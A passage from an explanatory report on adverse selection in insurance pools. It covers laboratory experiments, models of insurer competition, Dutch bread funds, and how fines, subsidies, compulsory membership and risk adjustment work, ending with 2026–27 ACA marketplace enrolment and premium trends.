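| Miyazaki and Spence, or Picard with several | 62.1 for 8.97 | 100 for 35.15 | 14.05 | 35.15 | 934 |
| Full-cover pool | 100 for 15 | The same | 15 | 15 | 1,050 |

Low risks like the full-cover pool least, although it has the largest total benefit. Insurers profit by attracting low risks, so competition pushes contracts towards what low risks want. Low risks' outcomes differ by less than 1, while a high risk's total cost ranges from 15 to 60.

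### A laboratory test

Riahi, Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette (2010), in *Competitive Insurance Markets and Adverse Selection in the Lab*, tested markets with one contract and with two. In each of 60 periods, four participants playing insurers posted their premiums, and whoever posted the lowest premium for a contract served every customer who wanted it. Customers could lose 200 tokens, with a 30% chance for high risks and 10% for low risks, so the fair premiums for full cover were 60 and 20 tokens.

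The researchers converted participants' tokens into chances of winning 30 Canadian dollars instead of 10, at a rate that gave customers a reason to act as if they all disliked risk equally. At that rate, full cover was worth about 32 tokens to a low-risk customer and 83 to a high-risk one. The second market added a policy with a deductible of 140, which paid only 60 after a loss and should have suited low-risk customers.

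| | Full cover only | Full cover or a deductible |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sessions | 5 | 6 |
| Customers in each session | 4 high risks, 4 low risks | 6 high risks, 4 low risks |
| Low risks uninsured, predicted | 100% | 0% |
| Low risks uninsured, actual | 68% | 52% |

Neither prediction came true. With one contract, the premium should have risen to 60, but it did so in only one of five sessions. It settled near the population average of 40 in three sessions and near 20 in the other. With two contracts, both types bought both policies in four of the six sessions and separated only partly in the other two. The low risks didn't learn to use the deductible policy. The share without any insurance rose from 43% in the first 30 periods to 61% in the last 30.

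The fall from 68% to 52% was not statistically significant, so Riahi and colleagues conclude that the second contract didn't clearly help. It may still have helped, since comparing five sessions with six can easily miss a 16-point difference. The second market also had a larger share of high risks, which raised the average fair premium for full cover from 40 to 44. That would have pushed some low risks out whatever contracts were on offer.

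The researchers explain the results by how customers judged the odds. Some high-risk customers refused full cover at less than its fair price, as if their risk were below 30%, and some low-risk customers paid more for cover than it should have been worth to them. If the two types see themselves as more alike than they are, a shared premium can last longer. An earlier experiment by Posey and Yavas (2007), which Riahi and colleagues summarise, supports the idea that customers were the main problem. Computers played the customers, and human insurers moved towards the predicted contracts.

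Insurers may have contributed too. Their profits were not significantly different from zero, as expected under competition, but average profits in the first market were negative in four of the five sessions. Losing 30 tokens in the period that counted for payment lowered an insurer's expected earnings by only about 30 cents. Insurers also started every period with new money, so none went bankrupt by charging too little. A real insurer with the same losses would have had more reason to raise its premium.

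### Price cuts that leave one insurer

Regulators can stop insurers from using small contracts to skim off healthy customers by requiring them all to offer the same cover. Insurers can still attract healthy customers by cutting premiums, if healthy people are quicker to switch for a lower price. *Adverse Selection and (Un)Natural Monopoly in Insurance Markets* (Kong, Layton and Shepard, 2024) shows that this price cutting can drive out all but one insurer.

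In Kong and colleagues' model, everyone buys insurance, but customers prefer different insurers, for example because one covers a nearby hospital. Sick people care more about which insurer they have than healthy people do. Kong and colleagues choose realistic values for the model from Massachusetts data. The following example uses those values, with sick people costing four times as much as healthy ones.

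In a hypothetical market of 10,000 customers, half are healthy and cost $160 a month in claims, and half are sick and cost $640. Five insurers each have 2,000 customers and fixed costs of $40,000 a month. At a monthly premium of $420, each insurer earns $20 per customer above average claims, just enough to cover its fixed costs. If one insurer cuts its premium by $1, it loses $2,000 a month from its existing customers but attracts 40 healthy people and 20 sick ones. These newcomers pay $419 each and cost $320 on average, so they add $5,940 a month after claims.

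Every insurer has the same incentive, so they keep cutting premiums to about $353, far below the average cost of $400, and all lose money. Even with only two insurers, the premium would be about $403, which isn't enough to cover their fixed costs. Only one can survive, and without rivals it can charge as much as the regulator allows. Under an assumed cap of $475, customers have less choice and pay more than when five insurers charged $420.

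This is closer to a public-goods game, as this report uses the term, although Kong and colleagues call it a coordination failure. All five insurers benefit if the premium stays at $420, but each gains by undercutting even if it is sure the others won't. Unlike the low risks who needed 46 people to join, the insurers can't solve their problem with a believable promise. A minimum premium would solve it by preventing undercutting, and customers could still pay less than they would pay a monopolist.

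The evidence comes from Commonwealth Care, a subsidised insurance market that Massachusetts ran for people on low incomes from 2007 to 2014. Four or five insurers each sold one plan, with standard rules for what patients paid for care. Comparing people who paid part of their premium with poorer people who could choose any of the same plans for free separates the effect of premiums from other changes. When a plan cut its premium by $1, it attracted healthier customers, and its average cost per customer also fell by about $1. The cut therefore paid for itself, even before counting any gain from having more customers.

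The market never became a monopoly, because the state limited how far premiums could fall and moved money from insurers with healthier customers to those with sicker ones. In simulations without such rules, only one insurer survived. A simulated minimum premium just above average cost was enough to keep three insurers in the market, and one about 16% above average cost kept all of them.

Kong and colleagues also studied the Affordable Care Act exchanges, where a federal programme that paid part of the bill for very expensive customers ended after 2016. States that had relied on it more lost more insurers. They attribute about a fifth of the fall in insurers per county between 2014–16 and 2017–18 to the programme's end.

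## Experiments and surveys on who joins a pool of mixed risks

Insurance records show who bought a policy but rarely why. People with different risks also differ in wealth, caution and what they know. In an experiment, researchers can assign risks at random and tell everyone what they are, which makes it much easier to see how differences in risk affect people's willingness to pool.

### Three people share a risky income

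Tausch, Potters and Riedl (2013), in *An Experimental Investigation of Risk Sharing and Adverse Selection*, put 120 students in groups of three. Each member had a risky income and, before learning how it turned out, chose what share of it to put into a group account. The account then paid members in proportion to the shares they had chosen. A member with income Y_i who pools a share s_i ends with

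(1 − s_i)Y_i + s_i × (s_1Y_1 + s_2Y_2 + s_3Y_3)/(s_1 + s_2 + s_3).

Each member swaps a fraction of their own income for the same fraction of the pool's average income, which gives more weight to members who share more. Suppose one member earns 130 and shares all of it, while the other two earn 20 each and share half. The shared account holds 150. The first member receives half of it, or 75. The others each receive a quarter, or 37.5, and end with 47.5 after adding the 10 they kept.

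Each participant played one of four versions of the game. They made three decisions, one in each of the three positions, with new partners each time and no feedback until the end. The table lists the possible incomes, which are equally likely unless it gives other odds. The "Alone" column gives the certain sum that each member would value as much as keeping their own income. The "Full pool" column gives the certain sum they would value as much as a pool in which all three share everything. Both columns assume that a member's utility is the square root of their income.

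| What differs | Member's income | Alone | Full pool | Average share pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 130 or 20 | 63.0 | 71.1 | 52% |
| Spread | 150 or 0 | 37.5 | 70.7 | 55.0% |
| | 130 or 20 | 63.0 | 70.7 | 62.2% |
| | 110 or 40 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 47.7% |
| Average and spread | 216 or 0 | 54.0 | 68.5 | 40.1% |
| | 130 or 20 | 63.0 | 68.5 | 48.1% |
| | 52 or 32 | 41.4 | 68.5 | 60.3% |
| Average | 130 (80% chance) or 20 | 100.3 | 72.1 | 17.9% |
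| | 130 (50% chance) or 20 | 63.0 | 72.1 | 36.5% |
| | 130 (20% chance) or 20 | 34.3 | 72.1 | 77.4% |

Tausch and colleagues worked out the equilibria for a family of utility functions that includes the square root. If all three members are risk-averse and have the same risk, sharing everything is an equilibrium. If only the spreads of their incomes differ, there is still an equilibrium in which all three share something. If averages and spreads both differ, such an equilibrium exists only at some levels of risk aversion. If only the averages differ, no such equilibrium exists, because the member with the 80% chance of a high income should share nothing.

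That last version produced clear adverse selection. Low risks shared 17.9% of their income, middle risks 36.5% and high risks 77.4%, and all three differences were statistically significant.

When members' incomes differed only in spread, the one significant difference was between the middle member and the safest one. This is probably because the safest member doesn't subsidise anybody, since everyone's average income is 75 in or out of the pool. The safest member's income has a standard deviation of 35 alone and 33 in a full pool, so they gain a little from joining and have little reason to stay out, even though they would share with someone who might earn nothing.

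When members' incomes differed in both average and spread, the two effects worked against each other. The member with the highest average income had the most to lose from subsidising the others, but also had a 50% chance of ending with nothing. These members shared 40.1%, far more than the low risks who differed from their partners only in average income.

### Less sharing, and less adverse selection, than predicted

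The 52% average in groups with equal risks is hard to explain. A member who shares alone gets their own money back, and once someone else shares, a risk-averse member does best by sharing everything. Members gain nothing by leaving the sharing to others, unlike in the equal-risk contribution experiment, and they don't need a critical mass before joining.

The researchers also predicted each participant's best choice from their measured attitude to risk and their guesses about what the others would do. With equal risks, actual sharing was about 30 percentage points below this prediction. With unequal averages, low-risk participants shared more than predicted and high-risk participants shared less, so there was less adverse selection than predicted.

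Generosity could explain why low risks shared too much, but not why high risks shared too little. A simpler possibility is that people who are unsure what to do choose something near the middle of the scale. They would then share less than predicted when the prediction is high and more when it is low. The participants had no chance to learn from experience, so practice might have removed some of these errors.

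Tausch and colleagues point out that their design could also exaggerate adverse selection, because real people rarely know exactly how their risk compares with everyone else's. But the participants got their risks by chance, and outside the laboratory, low-risk people may be less willing to share with people they blame for their high risk.

### Whether people expect the low risks to leave

A pool unravels only if the low risks leave and the middle risks then follow them. With square-root utility, a middle risk values a full pool at 72.1 and being alone at 63.0. If the low risk shares nothing, a full pool with the high risk is worth only 52.7, so the middle risk should leave too.

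The experiment tests this by giving the middle member the same income in every version, either 130 or 20 with equal odds, and keeping the combined average income of the other two the same. If middle members share less in one version than in another, they are presumably reacting to what they expect the others to do. They shared 53.3% in groups with equal risks and 36.5% in groups where only the average incomes differed.

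Participants also earned money for guessing the others' choices accurately, and the middle members' guesses were close to the truth on average. Middle members who expected the low risk to share 10 percentage points more shared about 5 points more. This correlation is weaker evidence than the comparison between versions, because people who plan to share may assume that others will too. Still, the middle members seem to have expected the low risks to leave and partly withdrawn before they did. A pool can therefore start to unravel before any premium rises.

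### Paying for someone else's genetic risk

A low-risk person who joins a mixed pool may be generous or may just dislike risk. Researchers can separate these motives by offering that person equally good cover without the subsidy to high-risk members. Mimra, Nemitz and Waibel (2019), in *Voluntary Pooling of Genetic Risk*, did this with 96 students in Zurich.

The students formed 12 "societies" of eight, which stayed together for ten periods. In each period, each member started with 1,000 units of money and might fall ill, which cost 700. The risk of illness had a genetic part, which the researchers set at 20% for four members and 40% for the other four. It also had a behavioural part of 20%, which members could reduce by paying for prevention.

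Everyone could buy full cover at their own fair premium. They could also name the most they would pay for a group policy, whose members shared a premium. This premium pooled all of the risk in half of the societies and only the genetic part in the others, where members who took more care paid less.

Suppose nobody pays for prevention. A low risk's own policy costs 280, and a group policy covering all eight people costs each member 350, so a low risk loses 70 by joining. If one low risk joins three high risks, the loss is 105. The loss shrinks as more low risks join, but it never disappears while there are high risks in the group. Since both policies remove all the risk, even an extremely risk-averse low risk does better with their own. This is therefore a public-goods game, with no critical mass of members that would make joining worthwhile for a low risk.

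Low risks nevertheless offered more than their own premium in about 20% of decisions, and about half of them did so at least once. Such offers were more common when the group pooled only genetic risk, at about 25% compared with 15%, though the gap narrowed in the last five periods. People may be more willing to pay for others' bad luck than for others' carelessness, or they may have expected a pool that covers carelessness to cost more. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

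The 20% figure may overstate generosity. High-risk participants offered more than their own premium just as often, although they had nobody to subsidise. Mimra and colleagues suggest that these participants were expressing support for pooling, but some people may also have bid carelessly. Some low-risk customers also overpaid in the laboratory market with human insurers.

### From generous people to a working pool

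Few of these offers led to a mixed pool. Low risks shared a policy with high risks in 6.3% of cases under full pooling and 9.6% when the group pooled only genetic risk, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four societies never had a mixed pool, four had one occasionally, and four had one often or always.

One society shows why it is hard to keep a pool going. At first, two of its low risks each in effect subsidised one high risk. In the second period, one of them raised her offer, which allowed a third high risk to join. She then cut her offer to zero and never rejoined. The other paid in all ten periods and eventually supported three high risks by herself.

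In the four societies with frequent mixed pools, three of the 16 low-risk members offered more than their own premium in every period. In the other eight societies, one of 32 did. How often mixed pools formed therefore depended on whether a society happened to include someone with unusually strong feelings about sharing. People who would help only if others helped too usually failed to find one another.

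Mimra and colleagues then ran a version with six low risks and two high risks in each society, and a smaller difference in risk between the two types. About as many low risks joined mixed pools as before. They also report that Gajdos and colleagues found 8% to 10% of low risks joining voluntarily in a similar experiment. The low level of pooling doesn't seem to depend on the particular numbers used.

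After the experiment, the students said which insurance system they would vote for. Of the 48 low risks, 43 chose one that included group insurance, and five wanted only individual insurance. Their votes were almost unrelated to how often they had offered more than their own premium. The 43 had done so in 88 of 430 decisions and the five in 10 of 50, about 20% in each case. The paper's text gives the figure for the 43 as less than 8%, but its table gives 20%.

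This may be consistent, since most of the 43 chose a system that offered both kinds of insurance, which would leave them free to buy their own policy. But it does mean that surveys asking whether people support pooling are a poor guide to whether they will join a pool.

### Dutch bread funds

Some real pools charge everyone on the same terms. In a *Broodfonds*, or "bread fund", up to 50 self-employed people in the Netherlands support one another during long illnesses. Members pay in each month, and the group eventually returns what it doesn't need. Members can choose between levels of contribution and benefit, but the terms don't depend on health. New members usually need an introduction from someone in the group, and sick members don't need a doctor's note. The first group started in 2006, and by February 2022 there were 622 groups with 28,215 members.

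*Managing Risk Heterogeneity in Risk-Sharing Groups* (Vriens and Buskens, 2020) uses a 2017 survey of all 230 groups that existed at the time. About half of the members (5,192) answered, and the main analysis includes 3,570 of them. Everyone surveyed had already joined, so the researchers couldn't study the decision to join. Instead, they measured commitment by asking, for example, whether members were proud to belong and whether leaving would feel wrong even if it benefited them.

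Commitment was lower in groups whose members differed more in how they rated their own health. The link was statistically clear but small. A group one standard deviation more varied than average scored about 0.04 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5.4. The link was stronger among members who considered themselves at least as healthy as their group's average, as one would expect if they mind subsidising others.

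Healthier members weren't less committed in general, although adverse selection predicts that they would be. This may be reassuring, or it may only mean that the healthy people who disliked the arrangement had left or never joined. Commitment was lower in groups that had existed longer. A single survey can't show whether commitment falls over time or whether the early groups were always less committed.

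Whether people join also depends on their alternatives. The low risks in Mimra's study could always buy full cover at a fair premium. Self-employed people in the Netherlands get no sickness benefits from the state, and private insurers may charge them a lot or refuse to cover them. A healthy member may therefore get a good deal from a bread fund even while paying for less healthy members.

### Solidarity or dislike of risk

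In the survey, members' commitment was much more strongly related to solidarity than to risk aversion. Members who scored one standard deviation higher on solidarity were about 0.38 points more committed. Risk aversion, which the researchers measured with hypothetical gambles, made no clear difference overall. It did make a difference among the healthier members, but only about 0.03 points per standard deviation.

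The solidarity result is partly built into the questions. The researchers measured solidarity by asking whether people had joined to do something for others, out of solidarity, or to be part of a group. Someone who gives those answers is almost bound to say they are proud to belong. Measuring solidarity separately and then seeing who leaves would be more convincing.

Vriens and Buskens ran an online experiment with 430 people in Britain. Participants first divided money between themselves and a stranger in 15 different ways, which gave a score for solidarity. They then played 20 rounds as freelancers in groups of ten. A healthy freelancer earned 900 points in a round and a sick one earned nothing. Members of the pool each paid in 300, sick members received up to 750, and the pool returned what was left. People who stayed out or left couldn't join later.

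The average chance of being sick was 20%. In some groups, individual risks ranged from 15% to 25%, and in others from 7% to 33%. Participants knew their own risk but not anyone else's.

About 12% never joined, and roughly half were still members at the end. People whose solidarity scores were one standard deviation higher were roughly 23% less likely to leave in any round. This is better evidence than the survey because the score came from a separate task with money at stake, although the score measures kindness to strangers in general rather than loyalty to the group.

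Risk-averse people were no more likely to join, but those who did join were more likely to stay. The result for joining is odd, because the pool was a good deal for anyone who disliked risk. With square-root utility, a person with a 20% risk would value being in a full pool as much as a guaranteed 713 points, and staying out as much as a guaranteed 576. Vriens and Buskens suggest that the pool looked risky to people who didn't know how many others would join or how often they would be sick. After a few rounds, members could see that it worked.

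*Social support among heterogeneous partners* (Vogt and Weesie, 2006) reports an earlier experiment on the effect of unequal needs in pairs who could help each other. According to Vriens and Buskens, inequality made people less willing to help, but risk-averse people were willing to share despite it. Risk aversion may have helped more clearly in pairs because there is less uncertainty about who else will take part when there is only one partner.

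The wider range of risks made no detectable difference to membership, which averaged 6.35 people in the more equal groups and 6.23 in the less equal ones. This isn't strong evidence that differences in risk are harmless. With square-root utility, everyone gains by joining except the people with risks of 7% and 10% in the less equal groups. Even if everyone had calculated perfectly, membership would therefore have differed by only about two people, and most of those who left must have had other reasons.

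### Leaving after a bad month

One of those reasons was illness among other members. The chance that a member would leave rose by 48% for each other member who had been sick in the previous round, and by 56% for each one who had just left. Departures tended to come in runs, after which the remaining group was often stable.

Vriens and Buskens had predicted such runs from a simulation, which they later published. In Vriens and Buskens (2022), *Sharing Risk Under Heterogeneity*, simulated members know their own risk but have to estimate everyone else's. Each starts by assuming that the others are like them. After every month, they update the estimate:

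new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × share of members who needed help.

Here ω is the weight they put on the latest month. If they aren't risk-averse, they stay as long as

own risk ≥ (1 − α) × estimate,

where α measures solidarity, from 0 for none to 1 for someone who doesn't mind the cost of helping at all.

A member with a 15% risk and α = 0.2 will stay if their estimate of the others' average risk is no higher than 18.75%. If three others in a group of ten need help in the same month and ω is 0.4, the estimate rises from 15% to 21% and the member leaves. If the others' true average is also 15%, leaving is a mistake, but the member can't return and never finds out.

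The researchers simulated 16,200 groups that varied in size, benefits, learning weights, risk aversion and solidarity. They also tested what happened if half the members needed help at once, for three months in a row.

| Range of risks | Members remaining if all know the average risk | Members remaining if they estimate it | Groups that fail completely when members estimate | Members remaining after the three bad months |
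|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 84% | 63% | 24% | 20% |
| 5% to 25% | 69% | 49% | 23% | 22% |
| 0% to 30% | 56% | 40% | 20% | 24% |

Groups whose members differ more in risk lose more members, mostly low-risk ones, as in ordinary adverse selection. But groups with more similar risks are slightly more likely to collapse completely. When members are nearly alike, a bad month that drives out one is likely to drive out the rest, whereas the high-risk members of a varied group stay.

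When members knew the average risk, 1,805 groups failed, almost exactly the number whose members had neither risk aversion nor solidarity (1,800). Either motive was therefore enough to keep at least some members in nearly every group, as long as nobody misjudged the risk. When members had to estimate the average risk, failures doubled to 3,625.

The percentages depend on the mix of settings the researchers chose, and nobody new ever joins a pool in the model, so pools can only shrink. Real bread funds should be steadier than the simulated or experimental ones, because only about 5% of the members surveyed had received support in the past year, while a fifth of the freelancers were sick in a typical round. *Sharing Risk Under Heterogeneity* recommends that groups tell members what to expect in the long run, so that they don't judge the pool by one bad month.

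### Not knowing one's own risk

A pool can break up when people don't know the group's risk, but not knowing their own risk can keep them in it. In practice, most people know something about their own risk and learn more over time.

In *Informal risk-sharing cooperatives*, Barbet, Bourlès and Rouchier simulate this process with 200 farmers. Half have a 10% chance of a bad harvest and half have a 30% chance, and no farmer knows at first which group they are in. Members of a cooperative share their income equally and leave if they expect to do better alone.

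A farmer starts out thinking they have a 50% chance of being a low risk. One good harvest raises that estimate to 56%, and one bad harvest lowers it to 25%. After nine good harvests and one bad one, which is typical for a low risk, the estimate is still only 76%. It takes about 50 harvests to be 95% sure. Until then, low risks underestimate how well they would do alone, and many stay in cooperatives with high risks. Cooperatives are clearly more mixed during this period than when everyone knows their risk from the start, but the effect fades as farmers learn their risk.

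Concern for others can then determine who stays. In one version of the model, members dislike ending up better off than the people they leave behind. This makes cooperatives smaller but more mixed in risk. A low-risk member's departure hurts the others more in a small cooperative, so members who learn late that they are low-risk are reluctant to leave. In another version, members care directly about their friends' welfare. Some farmers who have had several bad harvests then leave to avoid being a burden, so fewer people belong to any cooperative.

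It is hard to say how much of this happens in real pools, because participants in these three experiments knew their own risk exactly. The long-term care survey suggests that people often have only a vague idea of theirs, and bread-fund members may be no better informed. Solidarity is the best-supported explanation so far, because some low-risk participants in Zurich paid for others even when they could have bought equally good cover for less, though careless bidding may explain part of that. Risk aversion probably matters most when low-risk people have no cheaper cover available, and the bread-fund survey can't separate it from the shortage of alternatives.

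A direct test of the effect of ignorance would give two groups of participants the same risks and tell only one group who the low risks are. Mimra and colleagues suggest studying people's choices before they know their genetic risk, and such a study would be a good place to start.

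## Fines, subsidies and compulsory membership

Solidarity kept some low risks in mixed pools even when it cost them money, but too few stayed to sustain a large pool. Governments can also fine people who stay out, subsidise people who join, or make membership compulsory. The 100-person example shows how strong each remedy has to be. Full cover is worth 19 to a low risk and costs 10 to provide, while for a high risk it is worth 84 and costs 60. Insurers again base each year's premium on the previous year's costs.

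### Fines

With 20 high risks, a pool of everyone costs 20 per person. Low risks will pay at most 19, so only the high risks buy, at 60. A fine of 1 for staying out raises the most a low risk will pay to 20, which makes the full pool an equilibrium again. Low risks are then indifferent between buying and staying out, and a slightly larger fine would make them strictly prefer to stay in the pool.

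The same fine has no effect in a market where the premium is already 60. A low-risk person who joins pays 60 for cover worth 19, so they would rather pay any fine below 41. Small fines therefore turn a game in which staying out is dominant into a stag hunt in which the high-risk pool is the worse equilibrium. The table shows how many low-risk people must already be in the pool before the others will join.

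| Fine for staying out | Low risks needed, with 10 high risks | Low risks needed, with 20 high risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 of 90 | No number is enough |
| 1 | 40 | 80 of 80 |
| 5 | 26 | 52 |
| 11 | 15 | 30 |
| 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 41 | 0 | 0 |

With 10 high risks, the government needs the fine only until everyone has joined. The premium is then 15 and cover is worth 19 to a low risk, so nobody would leave if the government abolished the fine. With 20 high risks, the government has to keep a fine of at least 1 permanently.

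The first year is expensive either way. Low risks who join because of a fine of 41 pay 60 that year, and the premium drops only in the next one. With 10 high risks, each low risk loses 41 in the first year and then gains 4 a year, compared with having no insurance and no fine, so it takes more than ten years to come out ahead. An insurer could spare them most of this loss by returning its first-year surplus or by cutting the premium as soon as the law passed.

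Scheuer and Smetters point out that a delayed fine has to be larger. Suppose 30 low risks and 10 high risks have insurance when a reform begins, and the premium is 22.50. A fine of 3.50 is enough to keep the 30 low risks and attract the rest. If the fine starts a year later, the 30 low risks will have left, the premium will be 60, and the fine will have to be 41.

The Affordable Care Act's fine for going without insurance began in 2014 at $95 or 1% of income, whichever was greater, and rose to $695 or 2.5% of income by 2016. The tax authority could collect it only by withholding it from tax refunds, and about half of uninsured households were exempt. Congress cut the federal fine to zero starting in 2019.

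### A fine that rises with the premium

In the population with 10 high risks, they are again the only customers at first, and the premium is 60. A fixed fine of 41 gets the low risks to join, and so does a fine of 68.3% of the premium, which also comes to 41. Once everyone has joined, the premium is 15 and the proportional fine falls to 10.25, while the fixed fine stays at 41. Nobody in the example pays either fine, because everyone wants cover at 15. In a real population, some people would stay out anyway, perhaps because they can't afford the premium, and the fixed fine would cost them four times as much as the proportional one.

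Scheuer and Smetters instead set the two fines equal in the best equilibrium and compare their effects in smaller pools. In this example, the proportional fine is 68.3% of the premium and the fixed fine is 10.25. When the premium is 60, the fixed fine raises the most a low-risk person will pay to only 29.25, so low-risk people stay out of the market. The proportional fine is large enough that they start to buy.

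The general argument uses the average-cost and willingness-to-pay curves. The proportional fine equals the fixed one at the best equilibrium and is smaller in any larger pool, so that equilibrium stays where it was. Any smaller pool has a higher average cost, so the proportional fine is larger there and people will pay more for cover. Every smaller pool that would grow under the fixed fine therefore also grows under the proportional one, and some pools that would have shrunk now grow. The market reaches the best equilibrium from at least as many starting points. If a worse equilibrium survives, it has at least as many members as under the fixed fine, and its premium is no higher.

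The government doesn't have to know exactly where the best equilibrium is. The worst equilibrium improves in the same way as long as the two fines are equal at some premium below the worst equilibrium's premium under the fixed fine.

Scheuer and Smetters conclude that switching from a fixed fine to a proportional one is a Pareto improvement. This is right if the market ends up in the best equilibrium, but it can fail if the market stays in a bad one. Suppose the fixed fine is 5 and the proportional fine is a third of the premium. When everyone is insured, the premium is 15, so the two fines are equal. When only the high risks are insured, the premium is 60 and the proportional fine is 20. A low risk will then pay up to 39 for cover, which is less than the premium, and so stays uninsured and pays a fine of 20 instead of 5. The high risks still pay 60, so the only gain is the government's extra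 revenue from fines.

Before the national reform, Massachusetts's 2006 law set a proportional fine of half the cheapest qualifying premium, according to Scheuer and Smetters. In the example with 10 high risks, a fine of half the premium would not by itself move the pool away from 60, but it would reduce the number of low risks needed from 46 to 8.

Even a well-designed fine usually makes somebody worse off. With 10 high risks, everyone eventually gains from the move to a full pool. With 20, each high risk saves 40, but each low risk pays 1 more than cover is worth to them. Scheuer and Smetters show that a fine can make everyone better off only if the market has several equilibria and everyone would willingly stay in the best one without a fine. That condition fails if some people face almost no risk, because they would rather go uninsured than pay any premium that covers the pool's costs.

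### Subsidies

A subsidy for joining changes a low risk's decision as much as a fine of the same size for staying out. With 20 high risks, a subsidy of 1 makes the full pool an equilibrium, but reaching that equilibrium from a premium of 60 takes a subsidy of 41.

The two remedies differ in who pays. The government can't tell which buyers are low risks, so it has to subsidise the high risks too. A subsidy of 1 per person costs 100 a year once everyone has joined. If the government raises the money through an equal tax on the same 100 people, each low risk ends up 1 worse off than with no insurance and no tax, as with the fine. If the money comes from outside the pool, no member loses.

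A subsidy can also depend on the premium. Suppose the government promises that nobody pays more than 18 and covers the rest. At a premium of 60, it pays 42 per person and all the low risks join. With 20 high risks, the premium then falls to 20 and the subsidy to 2. With 10, the premium falls to 15 and the government pays nothing after the first year, because the coordination problem is solved and the low risks stay without a subsidy.

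Such a promise also prevents unravelling. If a few low risks leave and the premium rises, the others still pay 18 and have no reason to follow. But customers who pay a fixed amount don't mind how high the premium goes, so insurers have less reason to hold it down, and the government pays the increase.

### Compulsory membership

Compulsory membership removes the choice of whether to join. With 20 high risks, it raises the total benefit from 480 to 1,200, and the government doesn't have to work out the right size of fine. Insurers know from the start that they will cover everyone, so they can charge 20 in the first year.

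The 80 low risks would vote against compulsory membership if they knew their own risk, since each would pay 20 for cover worth 19. If the vote came before anyone knew their own risk, each person would face a 20% chance of the loss, value cover at 36 and vote in favour. With 10 high risks and the market price stuck at 60, even low risks who know their own risk would support compulsion, because it would give them cover worth 19 for 15.

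A law that makes everyone buy insurance may still let them choose how much to buy. Low-risk people can then pick the plan with the least cover, so adverse selection occurs in the choice of plan rather than in the decision to insure.

### Payments between insurers

Risk adjustment deals with selection between plans. Insurers with healthier customers pay into a fund that compensates insurers with sicker ones. With 90 low risks and 10 high risks, the average cost of full cover is 15, so an insurer would pay 5 for each low risk it covers and receive 45 for each high risk.

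In the market with competing contracts, a rival drew all 90 low risks out of the full-cover pool by offering 80 of cover for 12, and made a profit of 360. With risk adjustment, it would owe the fund 450 and lose 90. It would have to charge 13 to break even, and at that price the low risks prefer full cover for 15. This works only if the fund has a good measure of each customer's risk. Otherwise, insurers can still profit from customers who are healthier than their records suggest.

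Risk adjustment doesn't bring in people who have no insurance, and it can drive some customers out. In the population with 20 high risks, competition produces two separate contracts, one offering full cover for a premium of 60 and the other offering 26.2 of cover for 2.62. The small contract costs a low risk 14.91, counting both the premium and the remaining risk, against 19 for going uninsured. There are four low risks for every high risk, so each 1 that insurers pay in per low risk funds 4 per high risk.

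- With a payment of 4, the small contract's premium is 6.62 and its total cost to a low risk is 18.91, so the low risks keep it. Full cover costs the high risks only 44.
- With a payment of 5, the total cost to a low risk would be 19.91. The low risks drop their insurance, the payments stop, and full cover costs 60 again.

A fine of 1 for having no insurance would be enough to keep the low risks in at the higher payment.

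Geruso, Layton and colleagues (2023) show in *The Two-Margin Problem in Insurance Markets* that this conflict is common when people choose both whether to buy insurance and which plan to buy. A policy that moves some people to better plans can push others out of insurance. Suppose a basic plan costs 30 and a generous one 70, and risk adjustment changes these premiums to 35 and 60. The gap falls from 40 to 25, so someone who values the generous plan at 30 more than the basic one switches to it, but a healthy person who would pay at most 32 for the basic plan drops out.

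Fines can have the opposite side effect. They bring healthy people into the basic plan and lower its premium, and some customers then switch to it from the generous plan. Geruso and colleagues illustrate both trade-offs with data from Massachusetts. A government that strengthens risk adjustment may therefore also need a larger fine or subsidy.

### The American marketplaces in 2026 and 2027

From 2021 to 2025, customers in the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces received enhanced premium tax credits, a more generous version of the law's subsidies. Congress let the enhancement expire at the end of 2025. People with incomes above 400% of the federal poverty level, about $62,600 for a single person, lost their credits, while most others received smaller ones.

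The official count, CMS's *Marketplace 2026 Open Enrollment Period Report*, put sign-ups for 2026 at 23.0 million. That was only about 5% fewer than the year before, but sign-ups include people who later cancelled or never paid, according to *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* by KFF, a health policy research organisation. KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* shows that paid-up enrolment fell 12%, from 21.8 million in February 2025 to 19.2 million in February 2026.

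The decline continued into the summer. KFF's *Individual Market Enrollment Continues to Fall Through Mid-2026* (2026) covers everyone who buys their own insurance, including outside the marketplaces. Their number fell by 18%, from 25.2 million in June 2025 to 20.5 million in June 2026.

Many of those who stayed bought less cover. KFF had estimated that customers with tax credits would pay 114% more on average to keep the same plan. The average monthly payment after credits rose by 58%, from $113 to $178, according to KFF's *What We Know So Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment*. The rise was smaller partly because many people moved to bronze plans, which have lower premiums and higher deductibles, and because those who lost their credits entirely appear to have left at an especially high rate.

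#### How much of the premium increase is selection

Premiums grew by only 3.9% a year between 2019 and 2025, according to the *ACA Marketplace Premium Rate Tracker* from Families USA, an advocacy group. The price of the benchmark plan, which determines the size of the tax credits, then rose by an average of 26% for 2026 (KFF, *Higher premium payments could await most Marketplace enrollees*) and by another 13% for 2027 (KFF, *What to Expect During 2027 Open Enrollment*). McGough, Ortaliza and colleagues (2026) looked at insurers' own rate changes in *How Much and Why ACA Marketplace Premiums Are Going Up in 2027*. KFF's *In Preliminary Rate Filings, ACA Marketplace Insurers Largely Propose Double-Digit Premium Increase* (2026) gives insurers' estimates of how much of the increase comes from having sicker customers.

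| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in benchmark premium | 26% | 13% |
| Median rise across insurers | 20% | 15% (proposed) |
| Part that insurers attribute to a sicker pool | About 4 percentage points | About 4 more |

Selection therefore accounts for about a fifth of the typical insurer's premium increase in 2026 and a little over a quarter in 2027. Rising medical costs account for more. The underlying cost of care and drugs rose 10% for 2027, compared with an average of 8% in the last few years. Those 10 percentage points, plus the 4 from selection, nearly equal the typical proposed increase.

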